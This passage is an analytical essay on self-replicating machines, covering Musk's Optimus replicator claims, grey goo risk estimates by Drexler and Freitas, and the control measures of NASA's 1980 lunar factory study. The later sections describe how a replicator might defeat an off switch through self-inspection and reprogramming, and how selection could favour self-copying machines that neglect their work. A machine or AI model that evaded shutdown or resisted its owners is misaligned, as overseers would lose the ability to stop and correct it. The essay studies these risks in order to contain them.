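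Marinko hasn't shown that replication is impossible either, and he accepts that physics allows it. His evidence is a practitioner's list of processes that nobody has demonstrated together. He says a replicator has to rebuild its whole chain of production, from unsorted soil to precision parts, before its existing equipment wears out. An interstellar spacecraft starts at a disadvantage, because its voyage takes tens of thousands of years and the longest-lasting machines in space, the Voyager probes, have lasted about fifty. Ageing hardly matters on the way to the Moon or Mars, but it could matter after landing if a factory has to run for decades. One reader who follows the repair of old computers pointed out that after 20 or 30 years capacitors leak, plastics shatter and memories lose their programs.

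Ellery reasons that if humans are developing replicators, any other technological species would have done so too, and since there is no sign of their probes, no such species exists. Marinko suggests that there may be no probes because replication is too hard. The apparent absence of probes fits either view, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right about the engineering.

Marinko's view of the engineering is more convincing for now. Ellery's word "imminent" would be fair for a printed motor, and perhaps for a machine that prints most of its own structure, but not for a machine that starts with rock, because nobody has yet made even one working moving part from soil using only equipment made from the same soil. If someone did that for a motor, it would be strong evidence for Ellery's side.

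### Musk's von Neumann machine

In 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began to describe Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus as a replicator. He first did so on 3 February, after the programmer Ryan Dahl asked on X whether SpaceX's plans for computing in orbit were how von Neumann probes begin. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that copies itself at another star and sends the copies onward. Musk said yes and, according to Finviz (2026), added that no von Neumann machine would come before Optimus, which could build a civilisation "by itself on any viable planet".

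Musk's most specific version of the idea dates from about 23 March, according to *Elon Musk* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, a company that sells car accessories. Webull quotes him as saying that the first von Neumann probe would consist of roughly a million Optimus robots and a gigawatt of solar power, and that on a large enough planet or moon they could copy the whole system "entirely from local materials". In June Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether SpaceX should build such a probe. Musk replied in one line that it would consist of "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels". His reply describes no SpaceX project, budget or date, although The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) presents it as SpaceX's vision.

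The March claim differs from the one in February. A single humanoid robot is no more a replicator than a single factory worker is. A million of them might be, in the sense that the United States economy is one, if they could do every job that people do in mines, refineries and factories. The idea is at least coherent, and it avoids the need to design a special machine for each task. But American manufacturing alone employs more than 12 million people, and they work in factories that already exist.

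The weight is a problem too. If each robot weighs 60 kilograms, a million of them weigh 60,000 tonnes, or 600 times as much as NASA's seed. A gigawatt would give them about 17 kilowatts per tonne, nearly the same as in the NASA design. But NASA's 100 tonnes included the chemical plant, the machine tools and the solar canopy, while the 60,000 tonnes covers only the robots. Musk's short list doesn't include furnaces or chip factories. The robots would have to bring these or build them starting with hand tools, in which case all of Marinko's objections would apply.

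Tesla is some way from having a million robots, though output has risen quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report by The Information that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Making a million would take 38 years at 500 a week, but less than a year at Tesla's eventual target of about 20,000 a week. Musk said on an earnings call on 21 October that most of a line designed for a million robots a year was already in place at Fremont, California. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that he called the current stage "early production" and expected it to take a year, perhaps longer, to reach the full rate.

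On 3 December Musk told shareholders that he expected a very useful robot, made at scale, in roughly the last quarter of 2027, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. That article, a CNN report, adds that the chips and parts are not yet available in the quantities mass production would need. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Musk gave no number of robots, and that Tesla's report has a dash in place of a capacity figure for Optimus.

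The robots' abilities matter more here than their number. Lambert writes that most of them stay inside Tesla for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in its factories do specific, pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas, and their hands are fragile. On the October call, Musk said Tesla would need 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising tasks just to gather enough training data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). He also said about 10,000 things have to go right to produce one robot, and that production will move only as fast as the slowest of them.

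This is a fair description of the closure problem from someone trying to solve the easy version of it, with suppliers, roads, a trained workforce and a breathable atmosphere. Tesla's staff and machines build Optimus from parts that other companies deliver. An Optimus that could assemble another from those parts would be a real advance. It would roughly match what the Cornell cubes did in 2005, with a far more useful machine, but would still be far from making a copy out of Martian soil.

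### What could escape today

None of these machines could start a growing population without people looking after it. A Cornell robot that left its powered table would stop. The frog-cell clumps need a dish of loose frog stem cells to replicate, and a pond wouldn't contain those cells. A RepRap can't move, buy its own motors or put itself together. Its plans have spread worldwide, but somebody has to decide to build each new printer.

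An Optimus could presumably walk out of a building, and might hurt someone or break something, but it would still be only one robot, and it would need to recharge its battery. Lipson told Science News Explores that runaway copying isn't an issue while robots need people to make their parts, and that seems right for everything built so far.

By his argument, an accident could still happen, but the supply of parts would limit its size. Suppose a laboratory lost control of its storeroom and of robots that could reliably assemble copies of themselves. The robots could multiply until the storeroom was empty, so a laboratory with parts for fifty robots could end up with fifty more. To multiply further, they would have to steal parts, buy them or get help from people who wanted more robots.

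## What could a replicator do if it escaped on Earth?

In the worst accident anyone has proposed, microscopic replicators escape from a laboratory, feed on living things and multiply until nothing else is left. Eric Drexler described this scenario, now known as grey goo, in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, the making of things molecule by molecule. A self-replicating factory for the Moon or Mars would weigh tonnes and use rock as its raw material, so much of the argument about grey goo doesn't apply to it, although people often treat the two as one danger.

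### From a bottle of chemicals to the biosphere

Drexler imagined an assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell. Its arm, about a hundred atoms long, adds molecules to a workpiece one after another, following a tape of instructions. With the right tape, it could build another assembler. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that this would take 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions. He thought the arms, tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. He also assumed that the machine could place a million atoms a second. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times faster, and the fastest enzymes process nearly a million molecules a second.

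If a replicator made of about a billion atoms, mostly carbon, could copy itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion of them after ten hours. Together they would weigh little more than a milligram. About eight hours later they would weigh a tonne, and twenty hours after that they would outweigh the Earth. Something would stop them before then, but it might not stop them soon enough to prevent serious damage.

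To get from this arithmetic to the end of life on Earth, Drexler needed several premises:

1. Engineers can build a microscopic machine that copies itself in minutes.
2. The machine can feed on common materials, including living things.
3. It is tougher or more efficient than the organisms it competes with.
4. It spreads too fast for people to stop it.
5. A simple laboratory accident could let it out.

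If all five hold, such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", as Drexler put it.

The argument depends on the second premise. In Drexler's calculation, the replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals and stops copying itself when they run out, leaving perhaps a kilogram of machines in the bottle. Outside, it would have to break down wood, skin and soil, sort the useful molecules from the rest, and keep water and oxygen out of its workings. A replicator that could do all this would be a different machine from the one whose copying time he calculated. Drexler knew this, and in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) he recalls that the original book explained why sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and be "useful but harmless".

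He supported the third premise by arguing that artificial leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants. Solar cells capture a larger share of sunlight than leaves do, but a leaf also grows from air, water and a few minerals, and the plant replaces it when it dies. An artificial leaf would have to match all of that before its higher efficiency could let it crowd out real plants.

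### Why a fast replicator would heat the planet

Robert Freitas, one of the editors of the NASA study, granted that someone might build such a machine and calculated how fast it could consume life on Earth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) introduced the word ecophagy for replicators consuming the living environment as raw material. Freitas took the total mass of living things as 5 trillion tonnes, 23 per cent of it carbon. The smallest machine he thought could digest all of it had about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one such machine and its copies could convert all life on Earth in a little over two hours.

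Distance and shortages of particular elements would slow escaped replicators. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to spread worldwide from a single laboratory. Only a deliberate attack, with releases at a million evenly spaced sites, could cut that to 40 minutes. The designs that existed in 2000 also used so much sulphur, which is scarce in both organisms and rock, that copying might take up to 41 times as long.

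Heat is a more general limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules, roughly what a person eats in ten days. If the machines work fast enough, the Earth can't radiate the heat away without becoming hotter. He calculated the shortest possible time t for the last doubling, when the machines already make up half of the final total, as

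t = E / (4πR²εσT^4 − P)

where E is the heat released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε is how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature in kelvins and P is the power arriving from the Sun. The first term in the brackets is everything the Earth radiates, so the brackets contain the power left over for the replicators' heat. Without replicators, the two terms balance at 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. His results at 100 megajoules per kilogram were roughly these:

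| Average surface temperature | Warming | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 4 °C | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 19 °C | 4 months |
| 100 °C | 92 °C | 12 days |
| 227 °C | 219 °C | 3.5 days |

By these figures, replicators that consumed all living matter in Drexler's "matter of days" would produce enough heat to boil or burn it, since wood can catch fire at about 227 °C. They would have to stop doubling at full speed long before that. In one of Freitas's examples, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds warm the planet by 19 °C when they have converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter. To prevent further warming, each doubling must then take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

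So the machines cannot be both fast and inconspicuous. Freitas assumed that climate monitoring would immediately detect warming of about 4 °C, and concluded that replicators staying near that threshold would need about 20 months to finish. He thought this was ample time to mount a defence.

The 20-month estimate is doubtful. Keeping the planet 4 °C warmer for that long takes about 5 × 10^23 joules, but Freitas puts the energy in all living matter at about 10^23, so machines with no other fuel would run out after about four months. A second estimate in his paper, which considers a centimetre of still air above the ground, gives six months for a temperature difference of about 4 °C. However, 4 °C is a very high threshold for detection, since climatologists routinely measure changes of a tenth of a degree in the yearly average. The warning would probably come earlier than Freitas assumed, but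 with months left rather than nearly two years.

Much more efficient machines would also avoid the limit. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would divide all the times in the table by a thousand. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and pointed out that plants, after evolving for a very long time, still need about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

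### Slow, airborne and rock-eating variants

A replicator could stay below the heat threshold by spreading slowly, but Freitas estimated that it would then need to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter every year to outpace plant regrowth. Consuming it all at that pace would take many years, during which people could find the machines by examining samples of soil and water.

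He also considered replicators that would first multiply on something other than living things. "Grey plankton" would live on the sea floor and feed on methane, a carbon supply more than ten times as large as that in living things. Instruments could detect their heat once they weighed a total of about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them. "Grey lichens" would grow on bare rock using sunlight. Even if they covered all the land and caught 30 per cent of the light for eight hours a day, they would need 2.6 years to equal the mass of life on Earth.

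"Grey dust" is the most worrying case. These machines would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Each would be about half a micrometre across, mostly because it would need a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. If they were already spread around the world, they could dim sunlight by 1 per cent after 1.85 days and block it completely after two, so sunlight sensors would give only three and a half hours' warning. Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of tiny robots from each of a million sites, about one per town. The robots would carry pieces of a net that would cover the Earth and filter the air as it sank. One sweep would take about 24 hours, so it would have to start long before sunlight sensors could detect the dust. He hoped that dust counters like those in microchip factories could find the machines much earlier, if engineers could make the counters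 distinguish them from ordinary dust.

Freitas recommended that satellites watch the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and that people regularly sample land, sea and air. Satellites already find wildfires in much the same way, and they would be useful against a fast replicator. A small, stealthy attack would be much harder to catch. Freitas calculated that inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 monitoring robots. They would draw only about 10 gigawatts, but building them would require mastering the same technology they were meant to guard against.

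Readers soon criticized the analysis. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but had several concerns. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message in the same discussion, argued that even if every detail was right, the analysis wouldn't show that there was a safe path to nanotechnology, because more conventional weapons made with it, such as better fighter jets, would arrive first.

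### Could anyone build grey goo, and why would they?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked Drexler's first premise. He argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control the atom it was placing and all the atoms around it, and that there wasn't room for that many fingers because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without them by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said his machines would push molecules together mechanically, without water.

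*Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Drexler maintains that Smalley refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press, and he regards a 2006 review by the US National Research Council as the first competent judgment of his proposals. The review committee did not endorse them, however. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

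Smalley's objection, if correct, would rule out Drexler's hard, dry assemblers but not all microscopic replicators, because bacteria exist. Bacteria also show how hard premises 2 and 3 would be to satisfy. The fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, but each kind can digest only certain foods, and only within a narrow range of temperature and acidity.

In a joint report in July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that grey goo was possible, and no serious interest in developing it. They said nobody knew how to make a self-replicating mechanical machine at any scale. These findings gave governments good reason to worry first about other things, such as the health effects of very fine particles. But the academies were judging the foreseeable future, and didn't show that grey goo would break any law of physics.

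By then Drexler himself no longer thought manufacturers would need free-living replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that small robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would do the same work more simply. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the paper, compares an arm removed from such a factory to a light bulb out of its socket. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition.

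This removes the fifth premise, at least for ordinary manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center's list of what grey goo would need in one tiny package: a way to move, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a metabolism that turns random chemicals into usable ones, and equipment to build copies. A factory arm has at most the last of these, and an accidental release can't give it the other four, which nobody designed into it.

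Someone might still design them. The Center saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, but thought that blackmailers might want it and that irresponsible hobbyists might release it as they release computer viruses. Freitas suggested that researchers might also try to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve. This seems the most likely way for a laboratory accident to matter, because the researchers would already want a machine that could forage for itself, so an accident would only require losing control of it.

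### Joy's call to give up the research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that people should stop pursuing technologies this dangerous. He reasoned that a replicator can make more of itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas a destructive replicator might require little more than knowledge. Joy therefore wanted to limit the search for that knowledge. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, writes that Joy's essay alerted many watchdog groups to these dangers. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

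Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back responsible researchers, the people most likely to develop defences, so the world would face the same replicators with less protection. They also quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that German missiles fell on London, rather than British missiles on Germany, because Britain had banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875. This is a weak example because the German missiles came from a state weapons programme, and a ban on private experiments didn't prevent the British government from starting its own.

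Joy didn't trust the defences either. In late 2000 he said that a shield of the kind Freitas proposed "appears to be so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. He had a point, since releasing trillions of robots into the air would be drastic even if they couldn't copy themselves, as Freitas specified. By late 2003, however, he was saying that the technologies wouldn't stop on their own and that people should "give the good guys a head start".

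Freitas and Merkle disagreed with Joy less than it might seem. Freitas had already called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage and replicate on their own, though he would still allow computer simulations. He and Merkle wanted to ban the dangerous designs and regulate the rest, while Joy wanted to stop development much earlier, before anyone knew how to build either kind. The case for the narrower ban is stronger if manufacturers can do without free-living replicators, because they would then lose little by obeying it. Joy's position is stronger if the knowledge needed to build a safe factory would also give a hostile group most of what it needs to build a dangerous replicator, and neither side settled whether it would.

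### A factory that eats rock

Almost everything that makes grey goo frightening depends on its machines being small. Small arms move quickly, so small machines can copy themselves quickly, and they can get both carbon and fuel from living matter. The living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten times as much energy as that land receives from the Sun in a working day. Rock has plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron but provides very little energy, because most of these elements have already combined with oxygen and won't burn. The following comparison of Drexler's replicator and NASA's lunar factory assumes that nothing slows either of them down.

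| | Drexler's replicator | NASA's lunar factory |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of one | About 2 × 10^-17 kg | 100 tonnes |
| Time to make a copy | 1,000 seconds | One year |
| Raw material | Living matter, in the grey goo scenario | Soil and rock |
| Source of energy | The same living matter | Sunlight |
| Doublings needed to equal the mass of all life | 108 | 36 |
| Time for those doublings | 30 hours | 36 years |

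The factory needs far fewer doublings because it starts much bigger, but people would have decades to notice it. It wouldn't target living things, but like a badly run mine, it could destroy farms, forests or houses by digging them up, and it could poison a river with its chemicals.

A population could start only if enough of the system escaped together. One of NASA's mining robots could drive through a fence, but it couldn't make a chemical plant. The 10-tonne rover that Ellery and Muscatello designed for Mars could more plausibly start a population alone, because it carries machine tools and is supposed to produce everything else.

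Rain and mud would be bigger problems for an escaped replicator than a lack of sunlight. Earth gets more than twice as much sunlight as Mars, and its nights are far shorter than the Moon's two-week nights. But rain would rust the unprotected steel in Ellery and Muscatello's design, wet clay would clog equipment that sorts dry grains, and leaves and mud would cover the solar panels. The wheels and arms of a machine built for the Moon would also have to carry six times the weight they were designed for.

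The ores would be different too. Ordinary rock on Earth contains the common metals, but the Mars design also needs tungsten, which makes up only about one part per million of the Earth's crust. By the NASA team's formula, a machine that was 1 per cent tungsten would have to process roughly 10,000 kilograms of average rock for every kilogram of itself. It would need to find one of the rare deposits of tungsten ore.

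There are two reasons not to rely on this. The first is that the machine most likely to escape is a development model, which engineers would already have made work in air and in Earth's gravity, perhaps on local soil. Dyson's desert machine would be designed for Earth. The second is that Earth has scrap, such as cars and copper cable, which is much richer than any natural ore and already refined. A machine programmed to look for Martian minerals would probably ignore scrap, but a general-purpose robot that could recognise and dismantle an old motor might do better on Earth than on Mars.

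Even then, an escaped replicator would be hard to overlook. Each of NASA's 120-metre factories has a solar roof, and after ten years of doubling there would be 1,024 of them, covering about 12 square kilometres. They couldn't run underground instead, because the heat rising from the Earth's interior is only about a twentieth of a watt per square metre. A factory needs 1.7 megawatts, so it would have to capture all the heat from 34 square kilometres. Microscopic machines could be in the soil of a whole country before anyone saw one, but a tonne-scale replicator needs solar panels in the open, where satellites can photograph them.

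Destroying a factory should also be easier than building one. Freitas worked out a rule for microscopic replicators that applies here too. Defenders can hold a population steady if the ratio of defenders to replicators is at least the time needed to destroy one machine divided by the time it needs to copy itself. If a demolition crew takes a day to wreck a factory that takes a year to copy itself, one crew can hold about 365 factories steady. Three crews could contain the population of 1,024, and a fourth would begin to reduce it. If a microscopic replicator copied itself in 100 seconds and a defender took 100 seconds to destroy one, containment would require as many defenders as replicators.

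Neither calculation covers machines between these extremes. A replicator the size of a beetle or a rat could hide under leaves, scatter widely and perhaps copy itself in weeks. But it would need to fit a mine, a refinery and a workshop into its small body, and nobody has a design for such a machine. The crews' advantage over the big factory is large enough to allow for many mistakes, provided they can reach the machine and it does nothing to stop them.

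## How did NASA's 1980 study propose to keep control?

The NASA team that designed the lunar factory saw two ways to lose control of it. The machines could become too numerous for people to stop, or a machine could learn to prevent people from stopping it, which the team called unpluggability. The study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, covers both dangers in only a few pages and gives most of the proposed controls a sentence or two.

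### Counters, switches and crowding

The simplest control is a copy counter. The factory's instructions allow a fixed number of generations, based on how much output the owners want, and then copying stops. The team didn't expect excess copying to be much of a problem, and thought engineers might struggle just to keep the machines copying on schedule. A counter needs no contact with Earth, but it works only if every copy inherits it intact.

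The team also proposed a radio signal from Earth, on a special channel, that could cut the power to one factory, a group of them or all of them. This relies on each factory having a power plant that supplies everything else through a main line. Cutting that line stops the digging, refining and assembly together. An animal can't be turned off from a single place because every cell in its body produces its own energy. The team therefore thought large factories would be comparatively easy to control.

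This is convincing for a factory that works as designed, but the switch has to work in nearly every factory, because any that miss the signal will keep copying themselves. If it failed in one factory out of a thousand, the survivors could restore the whole population in ten doublings. That would take the lunar factories at least ten years, which is plenty of time to send the signal again or send a demolition crew, but machines that copied themselves in a day would need only ten days.

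The signal could also come from the wrong people. Elsewhere in the study, the team asked how factories would detect false signals and whether an unfriendly country could use such signals to disrupt the whole complex. Designers could protect the switch with secret codes, but the owners might be unable to use it if they lost the codes or if the receiver rejected a real command.

The team was more worried about machines of 100 to 10,000 kilograms. The 10-tonne rover that Ellery and Muscatello later designed for Mars is at the top of this range. The team thought that once such machines started copying themselves they might be hard to stop, and that a large population could become "almost physically impossible" to control. It gave no calculation, but compared such a population to a natural ecology. The main reason is probably the number of machines. The material in one 100-tonne factory would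 make a thousand 100-kilogram machines, and each could wander off separately. A small machine can have a main power switch too, so size alone doesn't make it uncontrollable, but control would depend on far more switches. The team recommended building in limits from the start.

One such limit would take effect when too many machines were close together. They might stop reproducing, stop working, report to a central yard for dismantling, or even fight duels and cannibalize each other. The team wanted to save the materials and information that the dead machines had collected.

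A crowding response could prevent a pile-up on the Moon, but it is poor protection against an escape. A machine that has just left its laboratory has no neighbours to trigger the response. Once the machine has multiplied, the response would mostly stop descendants in the middle of the occupied area, where they would soon run out of room anyway.

All of these controls depend on owners wanting the copying to stop, and the team expected some customers on Earth to want it to continue. It suggested that manufacturers might prefer to sell "mule" factories, which would make products quickly but lack a piece of software or a process needed for copying. It then predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the ability to copy, and couldn't see how any government or company would hold back the spread of the technology for long.

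### Can predators keep up?

For cases where people had already lost direct control, the team suggested predator machines, which it compared to the animals that park managers release to control other animals. A predator might attack only one kind of replicator, or it might be a "universal destructor" that takes apart any foreign machine and stockpiles the pieces. The team claimed that adding predators at a constant rate, such as the same number every day, could control an exponentially growing population if the rate of destruction was "far more rapid than that of replication".

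This seems wrong at first, because exponential growth always overtakes linear growth in the end. But the predators accumulate, and each one goes on destroying replicators for as long as it lasts. Suppose that the replicators multiply at a rate r, that a new predators arrive each day, and that each predator destroys k replicators a day. After t days there are at predators, so the number of replicators, N, changes at the rate

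N' = rN − kat

If there are N0 replicators when the first predators arrive, the solution is

N(t) = (ka/r²)(1 + rt) + (N0 − ka/r²)e^(rt)

The last term eventually outgrows the other one. If N0 is below ka/r², that term is negative and the population dies out. If N0 is above ka/r², the population grows without limit and the predators never catch up.

Suppose a small machine doubles its numbers every 30 days, and a factory builds one predator a day. Each predator destroys one replicator a day, or 30 in the time the replicators take to double, which surely meets the team's condition. The predators can eliminate the replicators only if there are fewer than about 1,870 when the factory starts. From 1,000, the population rises to about 1,430 in the first month and falls to zero after 77 days. From 2,000, it grows to about 600,000 after a year. The team's claim is therefore incomplete, because the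 predators must start early as well as destroy replicators quickly.

A single escaped machine would take about eleven months to multiply to the threshold of 1,870. After that, every month of delay would double the number of predators needed each day. Two years after the escape, the factory would have to make about 9,000 a day instead of one. If the replicators doubled every 15 days, the threshold would fall to about 470, because r is squared, and one machine would reach it in four and a half months.

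The equation overstates the predators' effectiveness in several ways. It assumes that they never break down or destroy a useful machine by mistake, and that the replicators never attack them. It also assumes that they destroy replicators at the same rate even when only a few remain, although in practice they would then spend most of their time searching.

The proposal also assumes that the predators can reach their prey. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains why this would fail among probes spreading through the galaxy. Predators that appear behind the expanding front also have to stop to copy themselves, so they don't catch up. Even if they copied themselves less often and moved faster, they could catch only the probes travelling in one direction. This is less of a problem on a planet, because people could deliver predators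 ahead of the front.

The team's claim holds under a different assumption. Ecologists often suppose that each predator kills a fixed fraction, b, of the prey each day, which gives N' = rN − bNat. The population then always dies out, however large it was at the start, because the number of predators grows until bat exceeds r. But this assumption also implies that a single predator could dismantle a million machines in a day if there were enough of them around. Dismantling takes time, so the first equation is more accurate when replicators are numerous, which is when the outcome is decided. A linear supply of predators would also win eventually if the replicators ran out of room, but by then the replicators would have covered everything.

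Letting the predators breed would reduce the number of escaped machines but might not eliminate them. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled predators that multiply by consuming other probes. With the numbers he chose for a single star that has room for 20,000 prey, the prey population settles at about 1,000, a 95 per cent reduction. The predators can't eliminate the rest because they die off when prey becomes scarce. Large numbers of prey also survived in his simulations of 500 connected stars. The remaining machines could start multiplying again as soon as the predators failed.

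In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) let the predators use raw materials as well. The predators then wipe out the original probes and keep multiplying exponentially, about as fast as the original probes would have. Both models use arbitrary rates, so they can't be used to predict how quickly any of this would happen. But the results suggest that a breeding predator either leaves survivors or becomes the next runaway machine. Factory-built predators that can't reproduce avoid both outcomes, so the linear supply was a sensible choice. The team also warned that predators would need careful control.

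### Defeating the off switch

For a replicator that could resist control, the team started from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order. The team thought the laws described very well what people want from robots but gave no way to achieve it. A robot would need common sense to follow them. As an example of what could go wrong without it, the team imagined a literal-minded operator who is told to drive a bulldozer into a parking lot and does so even if the lot is full of cars.

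Engineers could try to build rules into the hardware, where the program can't change them. The team doubted that this would work either. It argued that a machine able to copy itself in unpredictable surroundings would probably have to be able to reprogram itself, and that clever software can bypass read-only instructions. A replicator would also be good at physical work, so it could rewire itself. Leaving the rules out of the machine's stored description of itself might not help. Richard Laing, a member of the team, had shown in the 1970s that a machine could in principle reproduce by inspecting its own body, with almost no description to start from.

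The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent, conscious replicator. It hoped that people could teach such machines right from wrong. It also thought, without offering evidence, that the machines would probably follow a moral code better than people do.

The weakest step in the study's argument is the claim that a replicator must be able to reprogram itself. Bacteria copy themselves in soil, ponds and intestines without understanding their own instructions, and a machine might also manage with a fixed program that responds to its surroundings. The team's conclusion applies to machines that can plan and study themselves, but the team didn't show that every replicator has to be one. Importantly, though, it did notice that a replicator's intelligence could have access to the instructions it passes on, whereas an animal's brain can't edit its genes.

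The team first asked whether it was logically possible to design an off switch that an outsider could use but the machine could never get round. It didn't find an answer, so it asked instead what the simplest machine would be that could discover and disable such a switch. It decided that the machine would need at least four abilities. The team only listed them, but each has a fairly obvious use:

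1. Concept formation would let the machine arrive at the idea of an off switch, perhaps after seeing other machines stop.
2. Self-inspection would let it find the switch in its own body or program.
3. Automatic programming would let it write new instructions that bypass the switch.
4. Reconfiguration would let it change its own hardware, which matters most if the switch is a physical part.

A machine would probably need all four to work out how to keep itself running against its owners' wishes. The team thought research was urgently needed on whether the four were enough.

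This list is the most useful part of the discussion because a designer can try to leave out one of the capabilities on it. However, a replicator that maintains itself needs some self-inspection to find faults and some reconfiguration to repair them. That leaves concept formation and automatic programming as candidates for omission. Software that writes programs was a research goal in 1980 but is now in everyday use.

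The list also covers only machines that defeat the switch by reasoning. If a copying error removed the radio receiver from a machine's instructions, its offspring would have no receiver either, and the signal would not stop them even if they had no intelligence.

Sometimes people wouldn't want to use the switch even if it worked, because they would depend on the machines it turned off. The team asked whether anyone could unplug all the computers of 1980, or the Social Security Administration. Settlers on Mars who relied on replicators for air couldn't safely turn them off without another source of air.

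### Machines that neglect their work

The team also considered how a population of machines might change over generations. It borrowed from sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by evolution. The team pointed out that one objection to sociobiology, the demand to know where in the genes selfishness is, doesn't work for machines, because their behaviour comes from a program that people can locate and that each machine passes on to its offspring.

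Suppose one factory starts copying itself at the expense of its other tasks. Its offspring inherit this behaviour and multiply faster than ordinary factories. For example, imagine a thousand factories that divide their effort between making products and copying themselves, and double in number every two years. One factory among them concentrates on copying, and its line doubles every year. After ten years its descendants are 3 per cent of the population, after twenty they are half, and after thirty they are 97 per cent. This outcome requires no intent, and the owners might at first notice only that production was growing more slowly than the number of factories.

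More complicated behaviour could spread in the same way. Machines that repaired their own kind and dismantled other kinds would leave more descendants than machines that helped all kinds. The team thought it would be prudent for a machine to dismantle anything built very differently from itself, including its own badly damaged offspring. This would work a bit like an immune system while most machines were sound. But a mutant following the same rule might dismantle the sound machines because they differed from it, which is how predators arise in the model of Chen and colleagues.

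The team also imagined machines that faked the signals of kinship to get free repairs and energy, or to get close enough to another machine to take it apart. Machines that could detect the deception would have an advantage. If machines stayed together for a long time and depended on each other, they might also evolve to exchange favours. The team wondered whether machines this much like us should be set free.

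These later stages are speculative, but the argument about neglect rests on few assumptions. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich criticise a similar modern argument, Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Their online summary, *the selfish machine*, lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring survive. Self-copying factories meet these conditions more clearly than AI systems do, because people decide which AI systems to build.

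Replicators inherit their programs by design. Copying errors would cause some variation, and the team expected more because factories would adapt their offspring to new sites. Designers could interfere with any of the three conditions for evolution by correcting errors, keeping the number of generations small, or letting something other than the factory decide how often it copies itself.

### Von Tiesenhausen's chain of command

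The fullest plan for doing this came from Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer and another member of the team. In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), he divided the work of control among three levels:

| Level | What it consists of | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| I | A single factory | Runs and repairs itself, makes products, builds copies |
| II | A field of identical factories | Controls the growth rate and number of factories, ends growth at the planned capacity, reprograms faulty copies |
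| III | Several fields that make different products | Balances their output and coordinates the Level II controls |

Each level has an autonomous control system, which continuously compares the machinery with a stored model of how it should work and corrects any difference. An external control system uses stored programs to respond to events in the surroundings, and ignores anything below a set threshold. An intelligent system could handle unforeseen situations, but only at the top level. It would have no access to the autonomous system and could only coordinate and amplify what the external system does.

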